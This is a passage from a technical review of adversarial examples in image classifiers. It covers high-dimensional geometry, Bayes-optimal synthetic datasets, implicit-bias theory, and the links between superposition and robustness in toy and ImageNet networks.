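U is the highest density of the class, and it equals 1 if the class's images fill the cube evenly. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% for any number of pixels. In a cube with 150,528 dimensions, two random points are about 158 apart, so a distance of 1 is tiny by comparison.

The result depends on U being small. If a class occupies only a tiny part of the cube, U is enormous and the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized in this way. This is because high-dimensional regions have most of their volume near the surface. A ball in 1,000 dimensions loses 99.996% of its volume when its radius shrinks by 1%, so only a very small part of a region is safely away from its boundary.

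*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) measured how localized real image classes are by fitting a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and calculating the box's volume. For photographs of food at 96 × 96 pixels, the average class had a volume of about e^(−2.27n), with n = 27,648. At such a high density, the formula is uninformative until ε reaches about 141, and the maximum distance between any two images in the cube is only 166.

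The volume estimates are rough. The group had only 500 original photographs per food class and made 60 altered copies of each to get enough images, so a real class probably fills more space than its box. But the estimates would have to be too low by an enormous factor for the theorem to apply to perturbations of ordinary size.

The group then trained 192 classifiers on three sets of images, two of photographs and one of AI-generated pictures, each at four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels per side. On the food photographs, the most robust classifier at every resolution was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. To fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly, an attacker needed a typical change of up to about 4.5/255 per value at 64 pixels, but only 1.9/255 at 400. On all three sets, the change needed shrank as resolution rose.

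The geometric argument predicts the direction of this trend but is less accurate about its size, and its main premise fails for these images. On the cube, the ℓ2 length of the change an attacker needs stays constant as images grow, but for the ResNet-50 it rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. The theory of Simon-Gabriel's group, which concerns a network's gradients rather than the shape of the data, also predicts that larger inputs need smaller changes per pixel. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks cause the trend.

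Trained networks give a simpler reason to doubt that geometry makes fragility unavoidable. If some classifier withstands every attack on a picture, geometry cannot force every classifier to fail on it. The certified CIFAR-10 network described earlier provably withstands every attack up to 8/255 on 35.5% of the test pictures, while ordinary networks fail on almost all of them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere theorem as a geometric warning that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

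### Realistic images with a known best classifier

Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, so real photographs might force a choice between accuracy and robustness. To rule this out, one would have to know the best possible classifier. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, created realistic pictures for which it can be calculated:

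1. They took real photographs of faces and split them by an attribute, such as smiling or not smiling. For other tasks they took two kinds of handwritten digit.
2. They fitted a separate formula to each class. It combines many bell-shaped clouds, each wide in a few directions (10 for faces, 6 for digits) and thin in all others. Together, the clouds approximate a curved surface.
3. They drew new pictures from the two formulas and used these for training and testing.

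The formulas give the probability of any picture under each class, so the best classifier picks the class with the higher probability. Its accuracy was close to 100% on all 15 tasks, 12 with faces and three with digits. The pictures are somewhat blurred but recognisable and varied.

The best classifier's robustness depends on how thin the clouds are relative to each other. If they are all equally thin, the classifier withstands any perturbation shorter than half the distance between the two classes' surfaces. If one class is much thinner than the other in some direction, the classifier can be fragile. Suppose that in one direction both classes have mean 0, but class A has a standard deviation of 0.01 and class B has a standard deviation of 1. The best rule based on this direction alone assigns values within about 0.03 of zero to A and all others to B. This rule is about 98.7% accurate, but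 a change of 0.06 is enough to move any input from A's region into B's. Neither result depends on the number of pixels.

Richardson and Weiss made two versions of their datasets, one in which one cloud in each class was much thicker than the rest and one in which all were equally thin. Fooling the best classifier of male and female faces took an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.9 in the first version and 3.3 in the second. On these pictures, changes smaller than 1.5 are almost invisible, while changes of about 3 are obvious.

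They then trained ordinary classifiers on the equally thin version, where the best classifier is robust. One type was the support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary as far as possible from the training examples. A linear SVM can only use a flat boundary. An RBF SVM can use a curved one, because it scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples, and this similarity falls off smoothly with distance. The results for smiling faces were:

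| Classifier | Average ℓ2 perturbation needed |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 3.14 |
| RBF SVM | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM | 0.58 |

On all 15 tasks the convolutional network was accurate but fragile. Making it wider or deeper did not help, nor did increasing the training set to one million pictures, so too little data, the explanation suggested by Schmidt's group, is unlikely to be the cause. Adversarial training with TRADES produced a robust network at only one setting, and that network was much less accurate than the best classifier. Because a classifier can be both accurate and robust on these pictures, the loss of accuracy must come from the training or the network.

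Richardson and Weiss also tested the two-cloud model on data the size of a small photograph, with 49,152 values per picture. Each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face. The best classifier for this data is linear and robust, but a convolutional network trained on it was fragile. This is a counterexample to the claim that high dimension alone makes accurate classifiers fragile.

In these datasets, the best answer is known, as in a toy model, but the pictures are complex enough to be a fair test of a convolutional network. They show that ordinary training can produce a fragile network even when nothing in the data requires it. Richardson and Weiss made all the clouds equally thin by design, so this finding may not carry over to real photographs.

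On real faces and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the classifiers ranked in the same order. But the RBF SVMs were about 7% less accurate than the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, so they may have gained some of their robustness by giving up accuracy. Also, the perturbation lengths for the trained classifiers come from attacks, which can miss shorter perturbations. An RBF SVM's score is nearly flat far from its training examples, which could weaken a gradient-based attack and make the SVM look more robust than it is.

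### Why gradient descent can prefer a fragile network

Theorists have proved that gradient descent converges to fragile solutions in some simple settings. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) showed this for two-layer ReLU networks, but only for attacks on the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new examples.

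Frei's group study data made up of k bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. The group prove that training produces a two-layer network that classifies new points accurately but can be fooled by a perturbation much shorter than √d, even though another two-layer network withstands perturbations on the order of √d. The same perturbation fools any network trained this way on almost any input of a given class.

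In a similar setting, *Feature Averaging* (2024) compares a robust network with the one that gradient descent finds. The robust network has a separate unit for each cluster, which responds only to inputs close to that cluster's centre. The network found by gradient descent is about √k times less robust, and its units each respond to many clusters of the same class.

Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 100, with half the clusters in each class and very little noise. The centres are then about 141 apart. The network with separate units withstands any perturbation of length up to about 33. In a network with one unit per class, each unit responds to the sum of its class's 50 centres. An attacker can subtract a little of every centre in the correct class and add a little of every centre in the other. The shared units add up these small changes, so a total perturbation of length 10 is enough to change the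 prediction.

A rough calculation suggests why training favours shared units. With the loss functions that Frei's group consider, training tends towards networks that separate the training examples by a fixed margin with small weights. If the biases are ignored, giving each of 50 clusters its own unit takes about seven times as much total squared weight as using one shared unit, and ordinary training does not penalise the shared unit's fragility.

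The theorem is broad in some respects. It covers networks of any width and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a low enough loss and the training set is large enough to represent all the clusters. It does assume two layers and infinitely small training steps, and its condition on the clusters is strict:

$$k\left(m + 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\ln d + 1\right) \le \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\ln d + 1}{10}$$

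Here σ is the spread of each cluster, and m is the largest absolute dot product between any two cluster centres. For inputs the size of an ImageNet photograph, with perfectly orthogonal centres and σ = 0.1, the theorem allows at most eight clusters. With σ = 1 it does not allow even two. The constants in such proofs are often larger than necessary, so the effect may well occur outside these limits, but the theorem does not cover a realistic image classifier.

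### What adversarial training changes in theory

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* studies a data model that looks more like a photograph. Each input has many patches. A few contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and the rest contain a weak, non-robust feature hidden in noise. The features are all orthogonal. The network has two layers, moderate width and random starting weights with variance 1/d, where d is the number of values in a patch. Its units respond very weakly to small inputs, roughly in proportion to the cube of the input.

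At the start of training, the network's speed in learning a feature depends on the number of patches containing it times about the cube of its strength. If the robust feature is three times as strong as the non-robust one, the non-robust feature must appear in far more than 27 times as many patches to be learned first. If the robust feature is ten times as strong, the non-robust one must appear in far more than 1,000 times as many. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixel positions, so the assumption is plausible for moderate differences in strength but not for large ones.

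Adversarial training changes the outcome in this model because the attack replaces the correct class's weak feature with another class's. The weak feature then no longer helps the network predict the label, while the strong feature is too large for the attacker to remove, so the network learns the strong one. The theorem covers training with a one-step attack, but on real images such training can leave a network defenceless against PGD, a multi-step attack.

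The answer depends heavily on the data model. The same paper points out that ordinary and adversarial training of a linear classifier lead to the same solution in the two-cloud model with an ℓ2 budget, so that model can't explain why adversarial training helps.

The paper's experiments on real images support the theory only indirectly. Nobody has a complete list of the robust and non-robust features in a real picture, so such experiments must rely on proxy measures. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves a related result in another data model, where the features from ordinary training are fragile even though they generalise well. It also reports results for ResNet-34, a much deeper network than the theory covers. Features from ordinary training gave more than 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while those from adversarial training gave more than 65% clean accuracy and more than 42%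 robust accuracy. The theory predicts this direction of change, but so do many other explanations of adversarial training.

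## Superposition and adversarial examples in toy networks

The networks that Frei's group analysed are fragile because each unit responds to many clusters, so an attacker's small changes add up. Superposition creates a similar problem. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so it can't make every feature's direction perpendicular to all the others, and changing one feature alters the readings of others. Several studies between 2022 and 2026 used toy networks to test whether this interference is enough to cause adversarial examples.

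### How overlapping directions interfere

Suppose a layer represents feature i as a direction vᵢ of length 1. If aᵢ is the value of that feature, the layer's activations are h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and a later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. Stevinson and colleagues use the term "superposition" only when some decoder can still approximately recover the feature values.

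Recovery is possible when features are sparse, with most of them zero on any given input. If a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, and two of those are active with a value of 0.5, the interference is only 0.1. But an attacker who can change every feature by ε can push all 100 in the harmful direction and shift the reading by 11ε, with only ε coming from the feature itself. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the largest shift is about 1.4ε. Both figures assume that the attacker can change each feature separately, which is possible in these toy networks but not in a photograph.

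How much damage the overlap does depends on the arrangement of the directions. Stevinson's group illustrate this with two models that each fit three classes into two dimensions. In both, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). The third direction is (1, 1)/√2 in model A and (1, −1)/√2 in model B. Let the input be a list of the evidence for each class, with the most evidence deciding the correct class, and let the model score each class by projecting onto its direction. The scores for classes 1 and 2 in model B are then

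$$z_1 = x_1 + 0.71\,x_3, \qquad z_2 = x_2 - 0.71\,x_3$$

Evidence for class 3 therefore raises the score for class 1 and lowers the score for class 2. For the input (0.40, 0.60, 0), model B gives scores of 0.40, 0.60 and −0.14 and correctly picks class 2. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.12 can change the input to (0.46, 0.54, 0.085). Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the scores are now 0.52, 0.48 and 0.03, so the model picks class 1. Much of the perturbation went into the evidence for class 3, which looks irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2.

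In model A, evidence for class 3 raises the other two scores equally, so the best attack between classes 1 and 2 doesn't change that evidence. The same budget would narrow the gap between those two classes' scores by only 0.17, which is not enough to close it. However, model A gets this input wrong even without an attack. Its third direction lies between the other two, so the evidence for classes 1 and 2 adds up to a score of 0.71 for class 3.

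A third arrangement, with the three directions 120 degrees apart, has neither problem. Every pair overlaps by −0.5, so each score equals 1.5 times the evidence for that class minus half the total evidence. The amount subtracted is the same for every class, so the class with the most evidence always has the highest score, whatever the attacker does. Overlap alone therefore doesn't guarantee adversarial examples.

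### Sparsity and the network of Elhage and colleagues

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the network that most of the later studies use. It compresses a list of n features into m dimensions and then tries to reconstruct the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on any features that are more important.

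The smallest case, two equally important features in one dimension, shows why sparsity leads to superposition. The network can keep one feature and always output the average value for the other. Or it can represent them as +1 and −1, an arrangement called an antipodal pair. The outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are exactly right unless both features are active at once. If p = 1 − S is the chance that a feature is active, the expected squared errors are:

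| Strategy | Expected error | p = 1 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one feature | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.083 | 0.031 |
| Antipodal pair | p²/3 | 0.333 | 0.003 |

When features are always active, sharing the dimension produces four times as much loss as dropping a feature, but when each is active a tenth of the time, sharing produces only about a ninth as much. Larger networks behave similarly. As sparsity rises, they first pack features into antipodal pairs and then into denser shapes such as pentagons. An experimenter can therefore control superposition by changing the sparsity of the data, without changing the network's size.

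Elhage's group measure the number of features per dimension by adding up the squared entries of W, which roughly counts the features the network has learned, and dividing by m.

They also derived their attack from W. Output i depends only on input i unless there is superposition, which gives row i of WᵀW small non-zero entries for other inputs. The best ℓ2 attack on output i changes the inputs in proportion to that row. The group calculated this attack for every feature and used whichever did the most harm, limiting the size of the change to 10% of the average input length. Gradient-based attacks had worked badly because, on very sparse data, the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and gave no gradient to follow, so gradient masking can appear even in a network with a single layer of ReLUs.

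Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. A short calculation makes this plausible. If F features of length 1 share each dimension and their directions are evenly spread, every row of WᵀW has length √F. The attack can then shift an output by ε√F before the ReLU and the offset, so that output's squared error grows in proportion to F. The calculation ignores the errors the same attack causes in other outputs, so it explains the trend better than the exact figure.

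Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and noted that there are convincing explanations that don't involve it. In a brief experiment, they found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but removing it completely took large perturbations, with 80% of the length of the input.

### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

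In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the interpretability company Goodfire tested the link in both directions. They trained 30 versions of the same kind of network, each with 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often each feature was active in the training data, from 100% to 10% of the time.

Their main attack adds a little noise to the input, so that inactive ReLUs don't block the gradient, and then takes one gradient step with a budget of 10% of the average input length. They preferred this to the attack by Elhage's group, which targets a single output and so may not be the best way to raise the total error. Vulnerability again rose with sparsity and with features per dimension. When they repeated the experiment with the older attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability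 was about 0.99.

Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, which could explain some of the trend. Gorton and Lewis expect any such bias to work against their result, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for the attack to pass through. Adversarial training gives a cleaner comparison because it can change superposition while sparsity stays the same.

They trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable than ordinary ones and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. They suggest that ordinary training keeps interference low on average, while adversarial training has to keep it low in the worst case.

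The amount of superposition did not fully predict how vulnerable a network was. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs, even though some of the more vulnerable networks had less superposition. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension predicted. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

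That conjecture is plausible because the three-class arrangements above respond so differently to attack. In an antipodal pair, each feature overlaps with only one other, so the attacker can't add up many small contributions. Raising one feature also pushes the other's output below zero, where the ReLU discards the error.

The adversarially trained networks may be more robust only to one-step attacks. Gorton and Lewis trained them mainly on such attacks and tested them with the same kind. Networks trained this way on real images have sometimes failed completely under PGD. A one-step attack is less likely to miss weaknesses in a network with one layer of ReLUs, but a test with many steps would be needed to rule out such weaknesses.

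### Deriving the best attack on a classifier

The networks above reconstruct their input, so an attack on them increases an error but does not change a class. Stevinson's group moved the idea to classification with the task described earlier, in which the class with the most evidence is correct. Their network computes h = W_e x and then the class scores z = W_d h, with no ReLU. Let w_j be the row of W_d that reads out class j. To push an input from class j towards class k, the attacker wants to raise the difference between the two scores:

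$$z_k - z_j = (w_k - w_j)\cdot W_e x$$

Adding a perturbation δ to x changes this difference by g·δ, where

$$g = W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

For a perturbation of length ε, g·δ is at most ε times the length of g, and it reaches this maximum only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation is therefore

$$\delta^{*} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

The attack changes input i in proportion to vᵢ·(w_k − w_j), where vᵢ is the direction the network gives to that input. In trained networks, vᵢ was close to the readout direction of the class that the input supports. So the attack changes the evidence for an unrelated class to the extent that the class's readout direction overlaps with w_k − w_j, the difference between the directions of the two competing classes, as happened with class 3 in model B.

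PGD found nearly the same perturbations without using the formula. The match was slightly worse in larger networks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, the similarity was about zero. Adding a ReLU to the output did not change the figures for the two larger networks. In a separate test at half the budget, attacks without direct access to gradients matched the formula less well. On the largest network, the similarity was 0.79 for an attack that estimates gradients from small trial changes and 0.55 for one based on random search.

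This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. The formula holds for any linear network, with or without overlap, and PGD should come close to the best direction on a linear network because it follows the gradient. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. The agreement does show that PGD is a reliable attack in this setting, so its failures on uncompressed networks are informative.

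### Removing the compression

When Stevinson's group gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example at any perturbation limit the group tried. In such a network, each class's score depends only on the evidence for that class. An attacker can change the prediction only by giving another class the most evidence, which makes the new prediction correct.

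In a more targeted experiment, the group kept most of the compression but forced the direction for one class to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left the inputs for that class unchanged, as the formula predicts.

They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2. As the number rose from one to four, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% to 11.1% in networks with two dimensions and from 92.0% to 33.5% in networks with five. The 92.0% is hard to reconcile with the 1,000 failed attacks, since that network also had a dimension for every class. Mistakes on clean inputs may explain part of the shortfall.

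These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of overlap from the other effects of compression. Adding classes also gives the attacker more inputs to change and narrows the gaps between the leading classes. As Shi and colleagues note, the test without compression changes the width relative to the number of classes. It does not compare two networks of the same width and number of features, one with overlapping directions and one without. That comparison is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

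### Why attacks transfer between toy networks

The formula also predicts when an adversarial example made for one network will fool another. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of the other's, the overlaps are the same, so both networks have the same best attack on the inputs. If the networks arrange their features differently, a change that helps the attacker in one may have no effect in the other, or even work against the attacker.

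Stevinson's group controlled the arrangement by varying the correlations in the training data. In the first dataset, the inputs were independent. In the second, inputs came in pairs that tended to be active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and nearby classes were often active together. For each dataset, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds.

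| Correlations in the data | Similarity of overlaps, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Attack transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Networks trained separately can be vulnerable to the same adversarial examples because the data led them to arrange their features in the same way. Ilyas's group also attributed this transfer to the data, but specifically to patterns that predict the class. In the toy networks, correlations between inputs are enough to cause transfer, even if no input is a misleading clue to the class. The two explanations are compatible, and the toy result does not show how much each contributes to transfer between image classifiers.

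### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Independent researchers repeated the toy classification experiments in 2026 and confirmed the main trends. Robust accuracy fell as the number of classes per dimension rose, and attacks transferred better between networks with similar arrangements. The effect sizes were much less stable. The table compares the published robust accuracies with those from the released code and from the replication.

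| Network and source of the figure | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, published | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 2 dimensions, released code | 98.6% | 80.1% | 34.3% | 11.4% |
| 2 dimensions, replication | 100% | 79.5% | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| 5 dimensions, published | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |
| 5 dimensions, released code | 95.0% | 97.0% | 66.4% | 36.7% |
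| 5 dimensions, replication | 97.3% | 70.5% | 50.6% | 30.1% |

With ten classes in five dimensions, robust accuracy was 87.2% in the paper, 97.0% with the released code and 70.5% in the replication. The replication used a stronger attack, with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The paper describes restarts, but the released code lacked them. With that code, the five-dimensional network looked more robust than the uncompressed network of the same width. In two dimensions, the replication's networks were mostly more robust than the published ones, which the replicators attributed to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000.

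Results for the same ten-input network vary by 26 points depending on the attack and the length of training, so they can't be used to predict the size of the effect in an image classifier.

The replication also supports the point that similarity to the best attack is weak evidence of superposition. PGD matched the formula almost perfectly in all three sizes of network when it was allowed to continue after the prediction first changed. It also matched the formula in uncompressed networks, where the attacks failed. A random direction is also too easy a comparison, because random perturbations that happened to succeed had a similarity of 0.64 to the best attack for six classes in two dimensions, though only 0.21 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

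To explain the arrangements, Stevinson's group had proposed that networks keep features apart if they are often active together, but the replicators found this only when the network had enough room. In tight bottlenecks, such features moved towards each other and eventually shared a direction. Elhage's group had seen the same in 2022.

For the experiments on image classifiers, Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability* provides 80 newly trained vision transformers.

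### Whether adversarial training removes non-robust features

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition but only sketched a reason. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space.

Elimadi trained networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, multiplying the values of 30 randomly chosen "robust" features by 6.0 and those of the other 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels in the study, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, 0.88 and 0.90, the ordinary network dropped none.

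The striking match is largely due to the chosen amplitudes. According to the code in the paper's appendix, an active robust feature has a value between about 4.7 and 6, and a non-robust one never exceeds 0.2. The attack budget is 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. An attacker can therefore change a non-robust feature by five to seven times its largest possible value, but can't come close to erasing an active robust one.

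Storing the small features also does little to reduce the network's loss. Because the loss is a squared error, a feature that is 30 times smaller counts 900 times less. All 70 non-robust features together make up about 0.26% of the squared signal, so even a slight increase in interference from storing them could outweigh the benefit. Elimadi acknowledges that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio between the amplitudes. Data with a gradual range of amplitudes would show how small a feature must be before the network drops it, and whether that threshold changes with the attack budget.

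The choice of sparsity levels also favours the result. Elimadi left out levels of 0.7 and below, where both kinds of network drop most features, and levels of 0.98 and above, where both keep all of them. The four remaining levels come from the range in which adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features, so the finding that they dropped more at every level is partly a consequence of the selection. The effect is therefore limited to a middle range of sparsity, though the selection can't explain why the dropped features were exactly the small ones.

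The study counts a feature as dropped only if its direction has a length below 0.01. A feature whose direction has a length of 0.02 would count as represented, even though the network would pass on only 0.04% of its value. The ordinary networks that "dropped none" may therefore have represented the small features poorly.

Elimadi's first experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt the explanation. All 100 features had the same distribution, so none was less robust than another, yet adversarial training still made the networks drop more features than ordinary training did. Something other than a difference in robustness must have caused this, perhaps the greater harm that interference does in the worst case, as Gorton and Lewis suggested. The experiment with two amplitudes then shows which features networks drop first when some are much smaller than the attack, but not why adversarial training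 reduces superposition in general.

The word "non-robust" also has a different meaning here. For Ilyas's group, a non-robust feature helps predict a class until an attacker reverses it. Elimadi's networks have no classes to predict, and their robust and non-robust features differ only in size. Elimadi describes the data as an approximation for this reason.

### Sufficient, but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. The best evidence that it is enough is the comparison between compressed and uncompressed classifiers, because the task has no mislabelled examples or misleading inputs that could cause the errors instead.

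Superposition can cause adversarial examples without another cause, but it does not always do so. Three classes placed 120 degrees apart in two dimensions overlap and still can't be attacked. Elhage's group call this kind of arrangement the minimal possible superposition, and it works only when the network has one dimension fewer than it has classes. With four classes in two dimensions, a linear network must give the same scores to some inputs that have different correct classes, so it must misclassify some of them.

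Simpler toy models show that a classifier can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without superposition. The linear classifier for two clouds of points adds all its inputs into a single score. Nobody could recover the separate inputs from that sum, so they are not in superposition. Yet when each input carried a weak signal, the classifier got only 0.3% of attacked examples right.

Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, but testing that claim requires networks that also have other weaknesses.

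## Superposition and adversarial examples in image classifiers

Nobody has a full list of the features a trained image classifier uses, so researchers have to estimate its superposition with a proxy. A change in the proxy may reflect a change in superposition or in something else that affects the proxy.

Stevinson and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating the classes themselves as features, because the last layer of a classifier has a known direction for each class. Gorton and Lewis instead estimate the hidden features of earlier layers with sparse autoencoders. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* but reach a different conclusion about adversarial training.

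### How a sparse autoencoder estimates features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, often called a dictionary. In the version Bereska and colleagues use, a layer with N units has activations h, and the autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

The list z has D entries, where D is several times larger than N. Each entry is the strength of one direction, and the columns of W_dec are the directions themselves. Training minimises

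$$\lVert h-h'\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in z, so most of its entries are zero for any given image. A TopK autoencoder drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies TopK autoencoders to every layer of three vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2.

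Older methods, such as principal component analysis, find at most N directions, which is too few to cover the features of a layer in superposition, so the dictionary has to be larger than the layer. The directions in this larger dictionary are only candidate features because, as Shi and colleagues point out, an autoencoder will return some reconstruction even when its assumptions about the layer are false. It may split one feature into several directions, merge several features into one, or learn directions that the network doesn't use in its calculations.

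### Two proxy measures

Gorton and Lewis compare superposition across networks by training TopK autoencoders with the same k on each and comparing the mean squared reconstruction errors. If a layer packs in more features, more of them will be active on a typical image and their overlaps will be harder to untangle, so reconstructing from k directions should leave a larger error.

They write that they can't think of any other change in a network that would lower this error, but a drop in the number of dimensions along which the activations vary could also do so. Suppose that 95% of the variance lies along six axes. A dictionary with two directions per axis, one each way, can reproduce that part with six active directions. With k = 8, the error would be at most about 5% of the variance, however many features overlap within the six dimensions. Stevinson's group trained a network whose activations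 did vary this way, and interference between its class directions predicted attacks well. A network can therefore have a low reconstruction error and still have a lot of superposition.

Bereska's group count "effective features" instead. They add up the activity of each dictionary direction over many images and divide by the total for all directions. This gives each direction a share pᵢ, and the count is

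$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the activity is spread. Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one direction has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units N gives the effective features per unit, and the group define superposition as having more than one effective feature per unit.

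They checked the method on 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five dimensions. The autoencoder estimates correlated at 0.94 with the values calculated from the toy weights. The absolute numbers are less reliable. When the penalty λ was small, F kept rising as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split features into finer pieces. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks measured with the same settings and not reading F as a literal number of features.

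### Robust networks trained on ImageNet

Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet networks released by other researchers, one trained normally and the others trained adversarially at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They trained autoencoders on the output of each of the four main stages, with eight times as many directions as units and with k set to 8, 16 or 32. They rescaled each network's activations beforehand so that a network couldn't get a lower error just by having smaller activations. At a given sparsity, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction errors.

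The paper calls this network a ResNet-18 but gives the widths of its four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, so there is some doubt about which network was used. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between robust and ordinary networks, provided they all had the same architecture. It matters more for comparisons with Bereska's group, who used a ResNet-18.

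A second experiment counted how many dictionary directions were active on clean and attacked images. If an attack works by slightly changing many overlapping features at once, attacked images should activate more directions than clean ones.

| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
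| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 |

The superposition account predicts the jump in the last stage, which appears only under the stronger attack. But an autoencoder trained on clean images might need more directions for any unfamiliar activation pattern, whether or not interference produced it. FGSM images are also unfamiliar and barely raised the count in stage 4, though a single-step attack may also disturb that stage less. A test with random noise could help distinguish these explanations only if the noise moved the activations as far as PGD does.

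In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues tested whether autoencoders miss what makes an attack work. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs that a CLIP network classified correctly, along with attacked versions that it misclassified, and replaced the activations of one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The network still misclassified 98% to 99% of the attacked images with reconstructions in layers 2, 5 or 8, and 89% in layer 11. Autoencoders trained on ordinary images therefore preserve most of the attack. The reconstruction in layer 11 was also less accurate, and lowered accuracy on clean images from 100% to 86%.

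The main limitation of the ImageNet experiments is that they do not vary superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could change superposition in toy networks but not in a real one, so they changed robustness and measured the proxy for superposition instead. If adversarial training makes a network ignore fine textures, the network would have fewer features to store and would also be harder to attack, even if the overlap between features had never contributed to its vulnerability. Elimadi proposes a similar sequence for toy networks and leaves testing it on real ones, with sparse autoencoders, to future work.

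### Class directions in networks with a bottleneck

Stevinson's group varied overlap in image classifiers, but only in the last layer. They inserted a bottleneck of m dimensions just before the class scores, with m ranging from a fifth of the number of classes to the full number. According to the appendix, they used vision transformers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet-50s for STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs in ten classes. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled images, too few to train the transformer from scratch.

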